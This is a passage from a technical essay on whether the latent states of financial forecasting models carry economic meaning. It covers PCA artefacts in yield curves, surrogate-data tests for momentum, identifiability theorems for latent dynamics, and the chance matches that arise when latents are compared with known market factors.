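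The first component explains 97.8% of the variance of excess returns but only 51.7% of the variance of difference returns, where it takes ten components to explain 90%. The weights also lose their orderly shapes. In Eurodollar futures, another interest-rate market, the first component still explains 88.8% of the variance of difference returns. So a common factor can remain strong after the overlap is removed, but how strong depends on the market.

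### The case for an economic reading

A shape can be an artefact even if the quantity behind it has economic meaning. Diebold, Rudebusch and Aruoba (2006), in *The Macroeconomy and the Yield Curve*, build level, slope and curvature into their model through a fixed formula rather than using the shapes as evidence. They then estimate how strongly each was present in US yields every month from 1972 to 2000, and compare the level with inflation and the slope with capacity utilisation, a measure of how intensively firms use their plant and equipment. They report strong evidence that macroeconomic variables affect later movements of the yield curve, and some evidence of the reverse.

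This evidence comes from outside the yield curve, so neither the ordering of maturities nor the overlap between them can explain it. But it doesn't show that principal component analysis has identified three distinct forces. Diebold and colleagues plot the level next to its empirical counterpart, a simple average of a short, a medium and a long yield. If interest rates in general move with inflation, any method that averages them will show the link.

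Filipović, Pelger and Ye (2022), in *Shrinking the Term Structure*, also separate the shapes from their economic meaning. They show that slope and curvature are among the simplest building blocks of any smooth curve, and note that Crump and Gospodinov found the same shapes in weather data. But they find that a fourth, more complicated component of Treasury returns pays off in recessions. That component has an economic interpretation because of when it pays off, which a plot of its weights can't show.

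### Rotations in motor cortex

The same mathematics applies to time as to maturity, because observations close together in time are usually similar. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn proved that principal components can oscillate even when nothing in the data oscillates. Smoothness is enough to cause this, as is a single response that occurs at different delays in different recordings. Ordinary cross-validation, which checks whether a pattern recurs in data held back from the analysis, doesn't detect the problem because the held-back data is usually just as smooth. In their commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording note that such methods optimise a specific statistical feature of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

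Plots of latent states can be misread in the same way. A long random walk in many dimensions has neither momentum nor mean reversion. Over a window from 0 to T, its first principal component roughly follows cos(πt/T), which moves from one extreme to the other, and explains about 61% of the variance. The second roughly follows cos(2πt/T), which moves from one extreme to the other and back, and explains about 15%. Plotted against each other, the two trace a parabola. A reader could easily mistake the first for a persistent trend and the second for a reversal.

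Neuroscientists have debated whether the rotations found in motor cortex activity are an artefact of this kind. In a study published in 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. They treated the firing rates of all the neurons at each moment as one state, reduced it to a few principal components and looked for the planes in which the state rotated most consistently. The state rotated in the same direction across many different reaches, which they took as a sign that motor cortex generates movement through its own dynamics, somewhat like an oscillator. But firing rates change smoothly and are correlated across neurons, and a method that searches for rotations might find them in any data with those features.

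Elsayed and Cunningham tested this possibility in 2017 with surrogate data, which is artificial data that keeps simple features of the original but not the structure under test. Their surrogates had the same averages and the same covariances across time, neurons and experimental conditions as the motor-cortex recordings, but were otherwise as random as possible. They ran the original analysis on both, and a single linear rule for how the state moves fitted the recordings significantly better than it fitted the surrogates.

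A pattern that resembles a known artefact can still be real, and the surrogates tested whether the 2012 finding was more than smoothness and correlation. The result doesn't prove the oscillator interpretation, because surrogates can only rule out explanations based on the features they keep. Neurons that fire in a fixed sequence, for example, can also produce a rotation.

### Building surrogates for market data

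Surrogates for a market series need to remove momentum while keeping as many of the market's other properties as possible. One of the most important is volatility clustering, the tendency of large price moves, up or down, to follow other large moves. The simplest method is to shuffle the returns into a random order and add them up to make a new price history, but this also destroys the clustering. Subtracting the average return and then randomly flipping the sign of each return preserves it, because the size of each move stays on its original date.

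Phase randomisation splits a series into regular waves of different frequencies, shifts the starting point of each wave at random without changing its height, and adds the waves back together. Block resampling cuts the history into runs of consecutive days, draws runs at random (allowing repeats) and joins them end to end.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys | Can it test for momentum? |
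|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled returns | Every return, including extreme ones | Autocorrelation and volatility clustering | Yes, but clustering can cause false positives |
| Random signs | The size of each move around the average, and so volatility clustering | Autocorrelation, and any link between falls and later volatility | Yes |
| Phase randomisation | Average, variance and autocorrelation | Volatility clustering, most extreme returns and nonlinear effects | Not for linear momentum |
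| Resampled blocks | Most of the dependence within a block | Dependence over periods longer than a block | Only at horizons longer than a block |

Shuffling can produce false positives because estimated autocorrelations vary more by chance when volatility is clustered. A few turbulent weeks can dominate the estimate, but shuffling spreads those weeks across the whole history. The autocorrelations of the shuffled series therefore span a narrower range than chance would produce with the clustering intact.

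Phase randomisation can't test for linear momentum because it keeps the heights of the waves, which determine the autocorrelation at every lag. Every phase-randomised copy of Lo and MacKinlay's equal-weighted share index, for example, would show almost the same weekly momentum as the original. A model that learned this momentum perfectly could look no different from one trained on the copies. The method is more useful for claims about nonlinear patterns, such as Safari and Schmidhuber's finding that weak trends continue and strong ones reverse. Even then, a difference between the real data and the copies could come from volatility clustering, which phase randomisation also removes.

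With blocks of m days, the surrogates keep on average about 1 − k/m of the autocovariance at a lag of k days. Blocks of 20 days keep 95% of it at a lag of one day, half at ten days and none at 20 days or more. Surrogates with 20-day blocks would be a poor test of day-to-day momentum. But they work well for testing a claim that returns persist from one quarter to the next, because they keep short-term effects, such as stale prices, that might otherwise explain the result.

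Crump and Gospodinov use blocks for the opposite purpose, to preserve dependence when they estimate uncertainty. They resample difference returns, which don't overlap, and rebuild the yields from them, so the artificial yield curves contain the same built-in overlap as real ones. With a forecasting model, researchers should likewise randomise the raw returns before calculating moving averages, other input features and forecast targets. Shuffling finished features instead would also destroy the smoothness that may be causing the pattern.

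Researchers can feed the surrogates into a model that has already been trained on real data. If the internal curve keeps its shape, the shape doesn't depend on whatever the surrogates removed. To find out whether the model learned the pattern from the market, they also need to train a new copy on each surrogate and calculate the same statistic every time. With 99 surrogates, for example, the probability that the statistic from the real data is the largest by chance is 1 in 100. This retraining check is separate from the comparison with untrained networks.

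The best surrogate also depends on what the model forecasts. For a model that forecasts volatility, shuffling returns would remove what it was trained to predict, so its internal curve could change for reasons unrelated to momentum. Randomizing the signs of returns avoids most of this problem. This is easy if the model's inputs all come from returns, but harder with order-book data, because a fall that becomes a rise no longer matches the buy and sell orders recorded around it. If a drift profile still peaks in the middle of the window after training on returns with random signs, momentum in those returns can't explain the peak.

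## What theory says about the meaning of latent coordinates

Even a curve that differs from its surrogates may depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its state. Training rewards good forecasts, and many sets of internal numbers produce exactly the same forecasts. A latent variable is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine it, except for harmless changes such as order or scale. A good fit alone does not make a variable identifiable, but several theorems show which extra assumptions do.

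### Rotation in factor models

The simplest case is the factor model, which explains the returns on many shares by a few common factors:

r = Λf + e

Here r is the vector of returns, f contains the factors, Λ contains the loadings (each share's sensitivity to each factor), and e is the part of each return that is specific to one share. By convention, the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Now rotate the factors by any rotation matrix Q and rotate the loadings to match. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

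(ΛQᵀ)(Qf) = Λf

so every fitted return and every correlation stays the same, and no amount of data can favour one version. Suppose share A responds only to an oil factor and share B only to an interest-rate factor. A 45-degree rotation gives two new factors, and both shares respond to both of them, with loadings of 0.71 or −0.71. Principal component analysis picks one version by its share of the variance, a rule with no economic content.

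Rotation can also hide dynamics. Suppose returns contain two independent hidden components. From one period to the next, z₁ keeps 90% of its value and z₂ keeps −30%, and each receives a fresh random shock. So z₁ has momentum and z₂ tends to reverse. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

and the new coordinates follow the transition matrix [[0.3, 0.6], [0.6, 0.3]]:

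u₁(next) = 0.3u₁ + 0.6u₂ + shock

u₂(next) = 0.6u₁ + 0.3u₂ + shock

If z₁ and z₂ have equal variances, both new coordinates have an autocorrelation of 0.3 at one lag, 0.45 at two and 0.35 at three. A plot would show two similar, moderately persistent series and no sign of a reversal. But the matrix still contains both patterns. It turns (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.9) and (1, −1) into (−0.3, 0.3), so its eigenvalues are still 0.9 and −0.3.

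### What survives a change of coordinates

The same holds for any invertible linear map B. If the state becomes Bz, the transition matrix A becomes BAB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, and the readout weights c become cB⁻¹. The forecast k steps ahead, cAᵏz, doesn't change. The truth of a statement about how forecast prices respond to a change in observed prices therefore doesn't depend on the coordinate system.

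The eigenvalues alone are less informative about prices, because an asset's behavior also depends on the readout. For example, an asset whose return is z₁ + √3 z₂ has a lag-one autocorrelation of (0.9 − 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0, although the model's eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.3.

Even a simple stretch of the coordinates can change norms. The turning drift vector (cos πt, sin πt) always has norm 1. Doubling its second coordinate and halving the matching readout weight leaves the forecasts unchanged, but the norm now rises from 1 to 2 in the middle of the window and falls back to 1. Halving the coordinate instead produces a dip. The hump in Ray's drift profile could therefore depend on the units in which ARTEMIS stores its state. Its consistency loss measures distances in those units, so they affect training, but that gives them no economic meaning. The length of σ⁻¹μ, which Ray's market-price-of-risk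 penalty limits, would be safer to plot because a linear map changes the drift and the diffusion together and leaves their ratio unchanged, although this length would still have no sign.

Nonlinear maps preserve even less. Hasan, Pereira and colleagues (2020) prove in *Identifying Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* that any invertible remapping of the latent state gives another model that fits the data equally well. One of their test cases is geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of share prices, whose drift disappears after a change of coordinates. If dX = ½X dt + X dW, the drift of X grows with X, but log X has zero drift.

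| Freedom left in the coordinates | Eigenvalues of linear dynamics | Norm of the drift | Plot of one coordinate | Response in observed prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, scale and shift | Survive | Changes with scale | Survives, apart from its name, sign and units | Survives |
| Rotation | Survive | Survives | Changes | Survives |
| Any invertible linear map | Survive | Changes | Changes | Survives |
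| Any smooth invertible map | Can change | Changes | Changes | Survives |

### Why independence is not enough

One remedy is to require the latent variables to be statistically independent, as independent component analysis aims to do. This usually works for linear mixtures if the latent variables are not Gaussian. For nonlinear mixtures, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem has no unique solution without further structure.

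Independent components can be constructed from any two observed series, so finding them is no evidence of where the data came from. For the returns on a share and on an index, the first component can be each share return's rank among all share returns, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second can be each index return's rank among the index returns that occur with the same share return, scaled the same way. The two components are independent because the second has the same uniform distribution at every value of the first. Starting with the index instead gives a different independent pair.

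In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem about disentanglement, the attempt to learn one latent coordinate for each underlying cause. They assume at least two independent latent variables with a joint density, and place no limits on how these variables generate the data. Their argument needs a second set of latents that fits equally well, and one way to build it takes three steps:

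1. Convert each latent variable to a standard normal variable by matching ranks.
2. Rotate the normal variables, which stay independent because their joint distribution looks the same from every angle.
3. Convert each one back to its original distribution.

The new latents have the same distribution as the old ones, and a decoder that undoes the three steps produces the same data. But each new latent depends on all the old ones, so a representation that separates one set must mix the other. No method can identify the real set from the data alone.

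*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers only independent latents, though its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that steers some models towards the true variables. A researcher who relies on such structure has to say what it is and why market data should have it.

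### What time and changing noise can fix

Time order is one such structure. In the 45-degree example, u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated at any moment, but today's u₁ helps predict tomorrow's u₂. If we assume that the true components evolve independently, we can reject the rotated pair. This works only because the components differ in persistence. If both kept 90% of their value, every rotation would give the same transition matrix. With market data, researchers can estimate whether the persistences differ and test the fitted components for links over time. But they have little reason to assume independence, since share prices have often fallen when volatility rose.

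Some theorems instead use an auxiliary variable, an observed label such as the type of trading day. If the latents are independent given the label and their distributions change enough from one label to another, these theorems can identify the latents up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. One such result, by Yao and colleagues in 2022, uses 2m + 1 suitably different labels for m latent variables, so a 64-dimensional state like that of ARTEMIS would need 129. There is no obvious way to sort market history into 129 such groups.

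Hasan and colleagues prove that the latent state and its drift are determined up to a rotation, reflection or shift if the latent noise is equally strong in all directions and different latent states always give different observations, apart from noise. This is the special case in which the norm of the drift has a definite value, because the noise sets the unit of measurement. The two coordinates in the 45-degree example would still be mixed. The theorem does not cover ARTEMIS because ARTEMIS learns a diffusion that varies with the state and time.

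Identifiability also assumes unlimited data, and drift is hard to estimate from a finite sample. Hasan and colleagues trained their model on a 1,000-frame video of a ball whose motion followed an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. The mean squared error of the learned drift was 0.92, against a theoretical minimum of 0.20. They report that even a network given the ball's true position had difficulty learning the drift. Drift is likely to be harder to learn from market returns, because their predictable part is tiny compared with the noise.

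*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) finds a similar limit for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the latent representation of one part of the data from another. It proves that one such method, LeJEPA, recovers independent Gaussian latents up to rotation. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that the proof requires the model to have exactly as many latent dimensions as the world, and nobody knows that number for a market. *DSReg* (2026) describes a method that also removes the rotation, leaving only the latents' order and sign undetermined. It also notes that mixed latents can predict as well as separate ones, so forecast accuracy can't reveal the mixing.

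Changes in noise can also rule out the rotation. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system observed under two conditions with the same drift but different noise. Suppose the shocks to z₁ and z₂ both have a variance of 1 in calm markets, and variances of 4 and 2 in turbulent ones. In the rotated coordinates, the turbulent shocks have a correlation of one third, so a model that requires uncorrelated shocks in both conditions can rule out the rotation. If both variances rose to 4, the rotated shocks would stay uncorrelated and the model could not rule it out.

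Their theorem extends this idea to nonlinear observations. If each latent's noise variance changes by a different ratio between conditions, the data determine the latents up to order, scale and a possible shift. In simulations with five latents and nonlinear drift, the average correlation between learned and true coordinates was 0.998. It fell to 0.73 with only one condition, and to 0.75 with two conditions when every latent's noise changed by the same ratio.

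Calm and turbulent markets seem a natural application, provided that the drift is the same in both and the noise within each does not depend on the state. Volatility clustering makes the noise assumption doubtful, and the fading of trends that Safari and Schmidhuber report would violate the drift assumption if the two samples came from different decades. Researchers can partly check the assumptions by fitting the drift separately in each condition and testing the shocks for correlation, but they have no direct test of whether observed prices determine the latent state.

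Wang and colleagues offer a practical control for cases where the true latent coordinates are unknown. They applied their method to vibration data from a Norwegian suspension bridge, using low and high turbulence at similar wind speeds as the two conditions, and trained the model ten times. The average correlation between matched coordinates from different runs was 0.81, compared with 0.66 when they merged the conditions and 0.60 when they shuffled the turbulence labels. Researchers could make the same comparison with calm and turbulent trading days, but agreement between runs shows only that the coordinates are reproducible.

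### Regimes in returns and in prices

Market regimes rarely come with labels, but Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* that a model can sometimes identify them without any. In their model, a hidden regime determines the rule by which the latent state moves, and that rule can depend on several past steps. Within each regime, the next state is normally distributed, with a mean and covariance that are smooth functions of past states.

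The proof treats each possible sequence of regimes as one component of a mixture. Two smooth rules that differ anywhere must differ almost everywhere, so no component can be a weighted sum of the others. When the state itself is observed, this determines the number of regimes and their rules, but not their order.

When the observations are a transformation of the state rather than the state itself, the theorem requires further assumptions. If the transformation is piecewise linear and almost never maps two states to the same observation, the latents are determined up to an invertible linear map and a shift. For only their order, scale and shift to remain undetermined, the latents must also receive independent shocks, and their noise variances must change by different ratios between at least two regimes, much as in the work of Wang and colleagues.

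Balsells-Rodas and colleagues applied the model to daily prices of 100 US shares in ten sectors from January 2015 to May 2025. They used 11 latents, three regimes and five lags, and fitted the model once to log returns and once to log prices.

| | Log returns | Log prices |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | Low, medium and high volatility | Longer phases, with one matching rising markets and another flat or falling ones |
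| Latents | Little relation to sectors, and some barely used | Several match one or two sectors, and others act on the whole market |

Both datasets describe the same shares on the same days, so the meaning of the latents depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Researchers who claim that a model "found bull and bear markets" have to state whether they trained it on prices or returns.

The paper attributes the clearer latents in prices to the noise condition, arguing that taking returns puts the noise of different shares on a similar scale, so the variance ratios may not differ enough. This can't be the whole explanation. Once we know yesterday's price, today's log price is a constant plus today's log return, so the unpredictable parts of the two have the same variance in every regime. If the map from latents to data were linear, the ratios would be the same too. A simpler possibility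 is that price levels contain years of accumulated sector-wide movement, which dominates the data and is easy for a model to find. Accumulation also makes random series appear to have long phases, so the price regimes need to be compared with surrogates built from randomised returns.

Researchers can only partly check the theorem's assumptions. They can test whether the shocks within each fitted regime are normal and uncorrelated, and whether the variance ratios differ. But if real shocks have fat tails, a model restricted to normal shocks may fit extra regimes to account for them. The amount of data is also a concern, because most of the simulations used 10,000 separate sequences of 100 steps, whereas the share model trained on random extracts from a single 2,000-day history.

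### Why predictive models cluster regimes

JEPAs sometimes sort time series into regimes without any regime variable in the model. *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the Koopman operator, which turns any function of the current state into its expected value some steps later. The paper assumes that the data comes from several regimes and that a series never leaves the one it starts in. A function that equals 1 in one regime and 0 elsewhere then never changes along a series, so it is perfectly predictable and is an eigenfunction of the Koopman operator with eigenvalue 1.

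If the encoder outputs these regime labels, a linear predictor M that leaves them unchanged has zero prediction error. Regime labels are therefore one of several optimal solutions. A constant output also gives zero error, and so does the phase of a perfectly regular cycle if M can advance it.

To test the theory, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues simulated 18 types of series, including sine waves, trends and autoregressive processes. When they grouped the latent states of a JEPA with a nonlinear predictor into 18 clusters, average cluster purity was 65%, against 39% for an autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input. They also trained a version with a linear predictor, M. When M started as the identity matrix, it ended within about 2% of the identity. When M started from random values, the model reached the same low error and still formed visible clusters, but M ended up dense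 and far from the identity.

The algebra supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that keeping the predictor close to the identity selects interpretable, separate regime coordinates. The condition excludes quantities that change in a predictable way, such as the phase of a cycle. But it can't distinguish the regime labels from invertible mixtures of them, because an identity matrix is the same in any coordinates (BIB⁻¹ = I). The model may still separate regimes, since an invertible map keeps distinct clusters distinct, but identifying one particular coordinate as the bear-market coordinate requires further evidence.

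The assumption that regimes never mix is false for any market regime that is expected to end. Suppose a market has two regimes and a 5% chance each day of leaving the current one. The eigenvalue of the regime label is then 0.9 per day, and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 over ten days. The label is still partly predictable, so clusters may form, but it no longer gives zero error, and the model may learn other slowly changing quantities instead. Researchers can check how closely the assumption holds by comparing estimated regime durations with the forecast horizon.

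### Good results from wrong dynamics

A model can also perform its task well while its latent dynamics are wrong. The clearest evidence comes from world models, which learn how an environment changes and use this to choose actions. In simulated environments, researchers know the true dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three world models on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They measured what they call latent rollout consistency by comparing each model's prediction of its own latent state several steps ahead with the state that the encoder computed from what actually happened.

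Models trained for reward often scored well on the task even when their rollouts were poor. For TD-MPC2, reward and rollout consistency were essentially uncorrelated across 30 tasks (−0.11). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with its latent dynamics alone. The versions trained on images performed much worse on two of the three tasks, so the removed parts had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

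*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of how well separate training runs agree after the best linear alignment. Its own model learns from observations and actions without rewards, and trains on rollouts of many steps.

| Model | Agreement between runs | Rollout consistency after one second | Pendulum reward (maximum 1,000) | CartPole reward (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
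| DreamerV3 | 43.4% | 52.3% | 668 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5% | 15.5% | 911 | 894 |
| LeWM | 99.5% | 0.0% | 5 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive version | 95.5% | 97.7% | 826 | 232 |

The rewards are not strictly comparable, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were trained by attempting the tasks, while the other two models learned from recorded random actions. Even so, a good result on one of the three measures did not guarantee a good result on the others. LeWM learned nearly the same representation every time, but its rollouts were useless. The world2vec model had accurate rollouts on average but still failed at CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

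Accurate forecasts over a few steps don't show that a model has learned the system's true dynamics either. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained TD-MPC2 on a pendulum and compared it with simple alternatives, including one that looked up the most similar past observation. Over ten steps, the standard version scored 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best alternative scored 0.28. They then shifted the latent state and compared the model's response with that of a simulated pendulum. The relative error was 1.61, worse than the error of 1 from predicting no response. The mismatch may partly reflect their linear translation from latent states to observations, which could miss dynamics that the model stores nonlinearly.

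A financial forecaster trained only on its final error can also be right for the wrong reasons. Researchers can measure rollout consistency on market data because it doesn't require knowing the true dynamics, and ARTEMIS's consistency loss already trains for something similar. But researchers can't expect scores near 100%, because new shocks keep arriving. For a component that keeps 90% of its value each step, even the correct model explains only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the variance ten steps ahead. For the component that is multiplied by −0.3 each step, the correct model explains 9% of the variance one step ahead and less than 1% two steps ahead.

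## Matches with known factors in market data, and how often chance produces them

Most researchers who interpret the latent state of a financial model compare it with known quantities, such as volatility, recessions or the momentum factor, rather than relying on a theorem. They treat a match as a sign of what the model has learned. A match can be informative, but it can also come from the model's inputs, from how the researcher selected it, or from chance.

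### Volatility, recessions and sectors

*Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning of Latent Market States in U.S. Equities* (2026) presents a JEPA that compresses each trading day's data on about 500 US shares into one vector, the market state. The state is strongly associated with realised volatility and with how closely shares move together, but only weakly with the market's direction. It helps predict gradual recoveries but not the sudden onset of stress.

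Anyone could calculate volatility and correlations from the same share prices, so these matches show that the model kept a summary of its inputs. Recent volatility is the obvious baseline. The contrast with direction is more informative, because it gives little support to any claim that this state encodes momentum. Latent regimes in the study also align with shifts in news topics, although the model's inputs included no text. This comparison is stronger because it uses outside data. But news topics also differ on turbulent days, so a fair test would compare days of similar volatility.

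In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) use an autoencoder to compress 123 monthly series on the US economy into 32 numbers, which another network uses to forecast share returns. To check whether these numbers have economic meaning, they plotted the first two principal components and circled the months of the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions. The points form a smooth path through time that changes course in both recessions, and the recession months form separate clusters. Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder captures business cycles without recession labels.

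They ran no statistical test. On a smooth path, any 21 consecutive months lie close together, whether or not the economy is shrinking. A test could compare how far the state moved during the 21 months of the later recession with how far it moved in other windows of that length. But 30 years contain only 17 non-overlapping windows of 21 months, so the largest movement would coincide with the recession by chance about one time in 17.

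The recession labels also overlap with the inputs, because the committee that dates US recessions looks at series such as employment and industrial production, which are standard in macroeconomic datasets. The principal components of the raw series might therefore show the same clusters. Kim and colleagues compared the autoencoder with principal components for forecasting, where the autoencoder did better, but they did not compare the two for the plot. They could also have tested their interpretation of the clusters on a third recession, in 2020, since no training window extends past 2019.

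The overlap is more direct in the model that Alouadi and Lehalle (2026) present in *The Fundamental Structure of Risk*. Its encoder maps 22 characteristics of 239 large US companies, such as size, debt and news coverage, to 64 latent numbers. Training rewards it mainly for predicting how the companies' returns will vary together over the next year. Companies in the same sector form clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.38, against 0.28 for a rival autoencoder. (The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated clusters.)

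Alouadi and Lehalle acknowledge that sector is one of the 22 inputs. They argue that the latent space contains more than sector, because Apple and Juniper Networks share a sector but have a latent similarity of −0.23. But that difference comes from the other 21 inputs. To show what training added, they would need the same scores for the raw characteristics and for an untrained encoder.

The encoder never receives returns, so a comparison with returns is a better test. Alouadi and Lehalle list each company's nearest neighbours in the latent space and the companies whose returns correlate most with its own. Of the companies on at least one list, an average of 27% are on both, against 30% for the rival. Sector alone could produce a similar figure. If each list contained ten companies chosen at random from the same sector of 22 companies, the overlap would be about 30%.

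The model also forms ten long-short factors. Alouadi and Lehalle assign each one a "home sector", the sector whose companies have the highest average membership in the factor, and report that every factor has higher average membership inside its home sector than outside. This follows from how the home sector is chosen, because the highest sector average can't be below the average of the rest. The ratio of inside to outside membership is more informative. It is 3.06 for the energy factor but only 1.18 for one of the real-estate factors, and recomputing the ratios with shuffled sector labels would show which are unusual. The utilities factor gained 13% in two market crises, so it behaves like a portfolio of utilities, which is useful in a risk model. The model receives sector labels, however, so it has not discovered the sectors itself.

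### How many matches chance produces

Suppose a researcher compares each of the 64 latent numbers in the ARTEMIS state with 20 candidate patterns, which gives 1,280 correlations. Even if no latent is related to any pattern, on average 64 correlations will pass a test at the 5% level, and one will have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) beyond ±3.36. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one goes beyond ±3.36 is 63%.

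Harvey, Liu and Zhu raised this problem for finance in 2016. They counted 316 factors proposed to explain share returns, and argued that a new one needs a t-statistic above 3 rather than the usual 2. Even that threshold is too low for a search through 64 latents, since three or four of the 1,280 unrelated pairs would pass it by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, raises the threshold to 4.11. The number of comparisons has to include those the researcher tried but didn't report.

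All these figures assume independent observations, but latent states and market indicators usually change slowly. Suppose two unrelated series have persistence a and b, so that values k steps apart have correlations of aᵏ and bᵏ. Over N observations, the variance of the correlation between the two series is about

(1/N)(1 + 2ab + 2a²b² + …) = (1/N)(1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

The effective number of observations is therefore N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab). With 1,000 observations and persistence of 0.95 in both series, it is 51. The standard error of the correlation is then 0.14 rather than 0.03, so t-statistics calculated without adjusting for persistence have a standard deviation 4.4 times too large. The table shows how many of the 1,280 unrelated pairs would pass each hurdle if the researcher ignored persistence.

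| Hurdle for the t-statistic | Correlation needed | False matches, independent observations | False matches, persistence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (5% test) | 0.06 | 64 | about 840 |
| 3 (Harvey, Liu and Zhu) | 0.09 | 3.5 | about 640 |
| 3.36 | 0.11 | 1 | about 570 |
| 4.11 (Bonferroni) | 0.13 | 0.05 | about 450 |

With persistence this high, the largest of the 1,280 chance correlations would typically be about 0.45, which would look like a discovery in most papers.

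The return over the past 20 days, a common measure of momentum, has a persistence (day-to-day correlation) of 0.95 even when daily returns are unpredictable, because neighbouring values share 19 of their 20 days. But if either series has no persistence, ab is zero and all 1,000 observations count. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the problem by comparing the unpredictable part of each latent's daily change with a factor's daily return.

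As persistence approaches 1, the effective sample size falls almost to zero. Granger and Newbold showed this in 1974 when they regressed independent random walks on each other and about three quarters of the slopes looked significant at the 5% level. Economists call this spurious regression. Price levels are close to random walks, and a latent path that adds up random shocks, as the ARTEMIS path does, can be too.

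One procedure accounts for both persistence and the number of comparisons. The researcher shifts all 20 patterns by the same random number of days relative to the latents, wrapping the end of the record around to the start, and notes the largest of the 1,280 correlations. After 1,000 such shifts, a match in the unshifted data counts only if its correlation exceeds the largest one from at least 95% of the shifts. Shifting preserves the persistence of every series and the relationships among the patterns, but breaks their alignment with the latents. The procedure works less well if the market's behaviour has changed a lot over the record.

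### Stock codes with weak factor profiles

These calculations matter for PRISM-VQ, a model that Kim and Song (2026) describe in *Vector-Quantized Discrete Latent Factors Meet Financial Priors*. Each day, the model assigns every share in a Chinese or US index to one of 512 codes, which are prototypes learned in training. To interpret the codes, Kim and Song correlated each code's returns with those of 13 known factors, including momentum, value and short-term reversal. One US code correlates most strongly with profitability, low risk and momentum, which they describe as a quality-growth profile. The highest correlations are about 0.12.

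The paper gives no chance level for these correlations, but a rough one is easy to work out. With 512 codes and 13 factors, there are 6,656 correlations in each market. The test period, from 2022 to 2024, has about 750 trading days, so the standard error of each correlation is at least 0.037. The largest of 6,656 chance correlations would be around 0.14. If the model used only 100 of the codes, the largest would still be around 0.12. The reported maximum is no larger than chance would produce.

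Kim and Song interpret the low correlations as a sign that the codes combine factors rather than copy single ones. This is possible, especially since the decoder receives the 13 factors separately, which makes storing them in the codes less useful. But a meaningless code would also have low correlations. A regression of each code's returns on all 13 factors would test for combinations directly. With 750 independent days, 13 unrelated factors would explain about 1.7% of the variance by chance.

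Their other evidence is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In a two-dimensional plot, the ten most common US codes form well-separated clusters, but one of the training losses pushes the codes apart, so the separation is not evidence of economic meaning. Between 4.9% and 7.4% of shares keep their code from one month to the next, compared with the 1% expected by chance if all codes were used equally. Unequal use would raise that baseline. If ten codes each held 5% of the shares, chance matches in those codes alone would be 2.5%. More than 92% of shares change code from one month to the next, so a code is more likely to describe a temporary condition than a type of company.

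### When a mismatch also counts as success

Other studies also treat weak agreement as a finding. Owoeye (2026), in *Latent Structural Similarity Networks for Unsupervised Discovery in Multivariate Time Series*, trained an autoencoder on a year of hourly returns for 20 cryptocurrencies and linked the 64 of 190 possible pairs whose latent vectors passed a similarity threshold. Owoeye then tested the linked pairs for cointegration, a form of mean reversion in which some weighted difference between two prices tends to return to a stable level. Sixteen pairs passed, and Owoeye suggests that the other 48 share a broader kind of similarity.

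The pass rate among the 126 pairs that the network left out is missing. If a quarter of those are also cointegrated, latent similarity carries no information about cointegration. There is little reason to expect latent similarity to be informative, because the autoencoder's inputs were normalised returns over 30 hours at a time, while cointegration concerns price levels over the whole year. The similarity threshold, a cosine of 0.90, is also less strict than it sounds, because the encoder's outputs can't be negative. Random vectors with coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average cosine of about 0.75.

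*Latent Velocity Spikes as Label-Free Market Instability Alerts* describes a system that raises an alarm when the market's latent state moves abruptly. On data from 2022 to 2026, the alarms overlapped little with the regimes found by a two-state hidden Markov model, a standard method of inferring unobserved regimes from returns. The paper suggests that the alarms therefore complement the model. But random alarms would also overlap little. If the alarms cover 5% of days and the turbulent regime covers 20%, only about 4% of the days in either group would fall in both by chance. To show that the alarms complement the Markov model, researchers would need evidence that they precede losses or volatility that the model misses.

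Comparing a latent with a known factor can support an interpretation only if some result would have counted against it. No result can count against it if researchers take a high correlation as evidence that the latent has captured the factor and a low one as evidence that it has captured something richer.

### Whether a factor lies in the span of the latents

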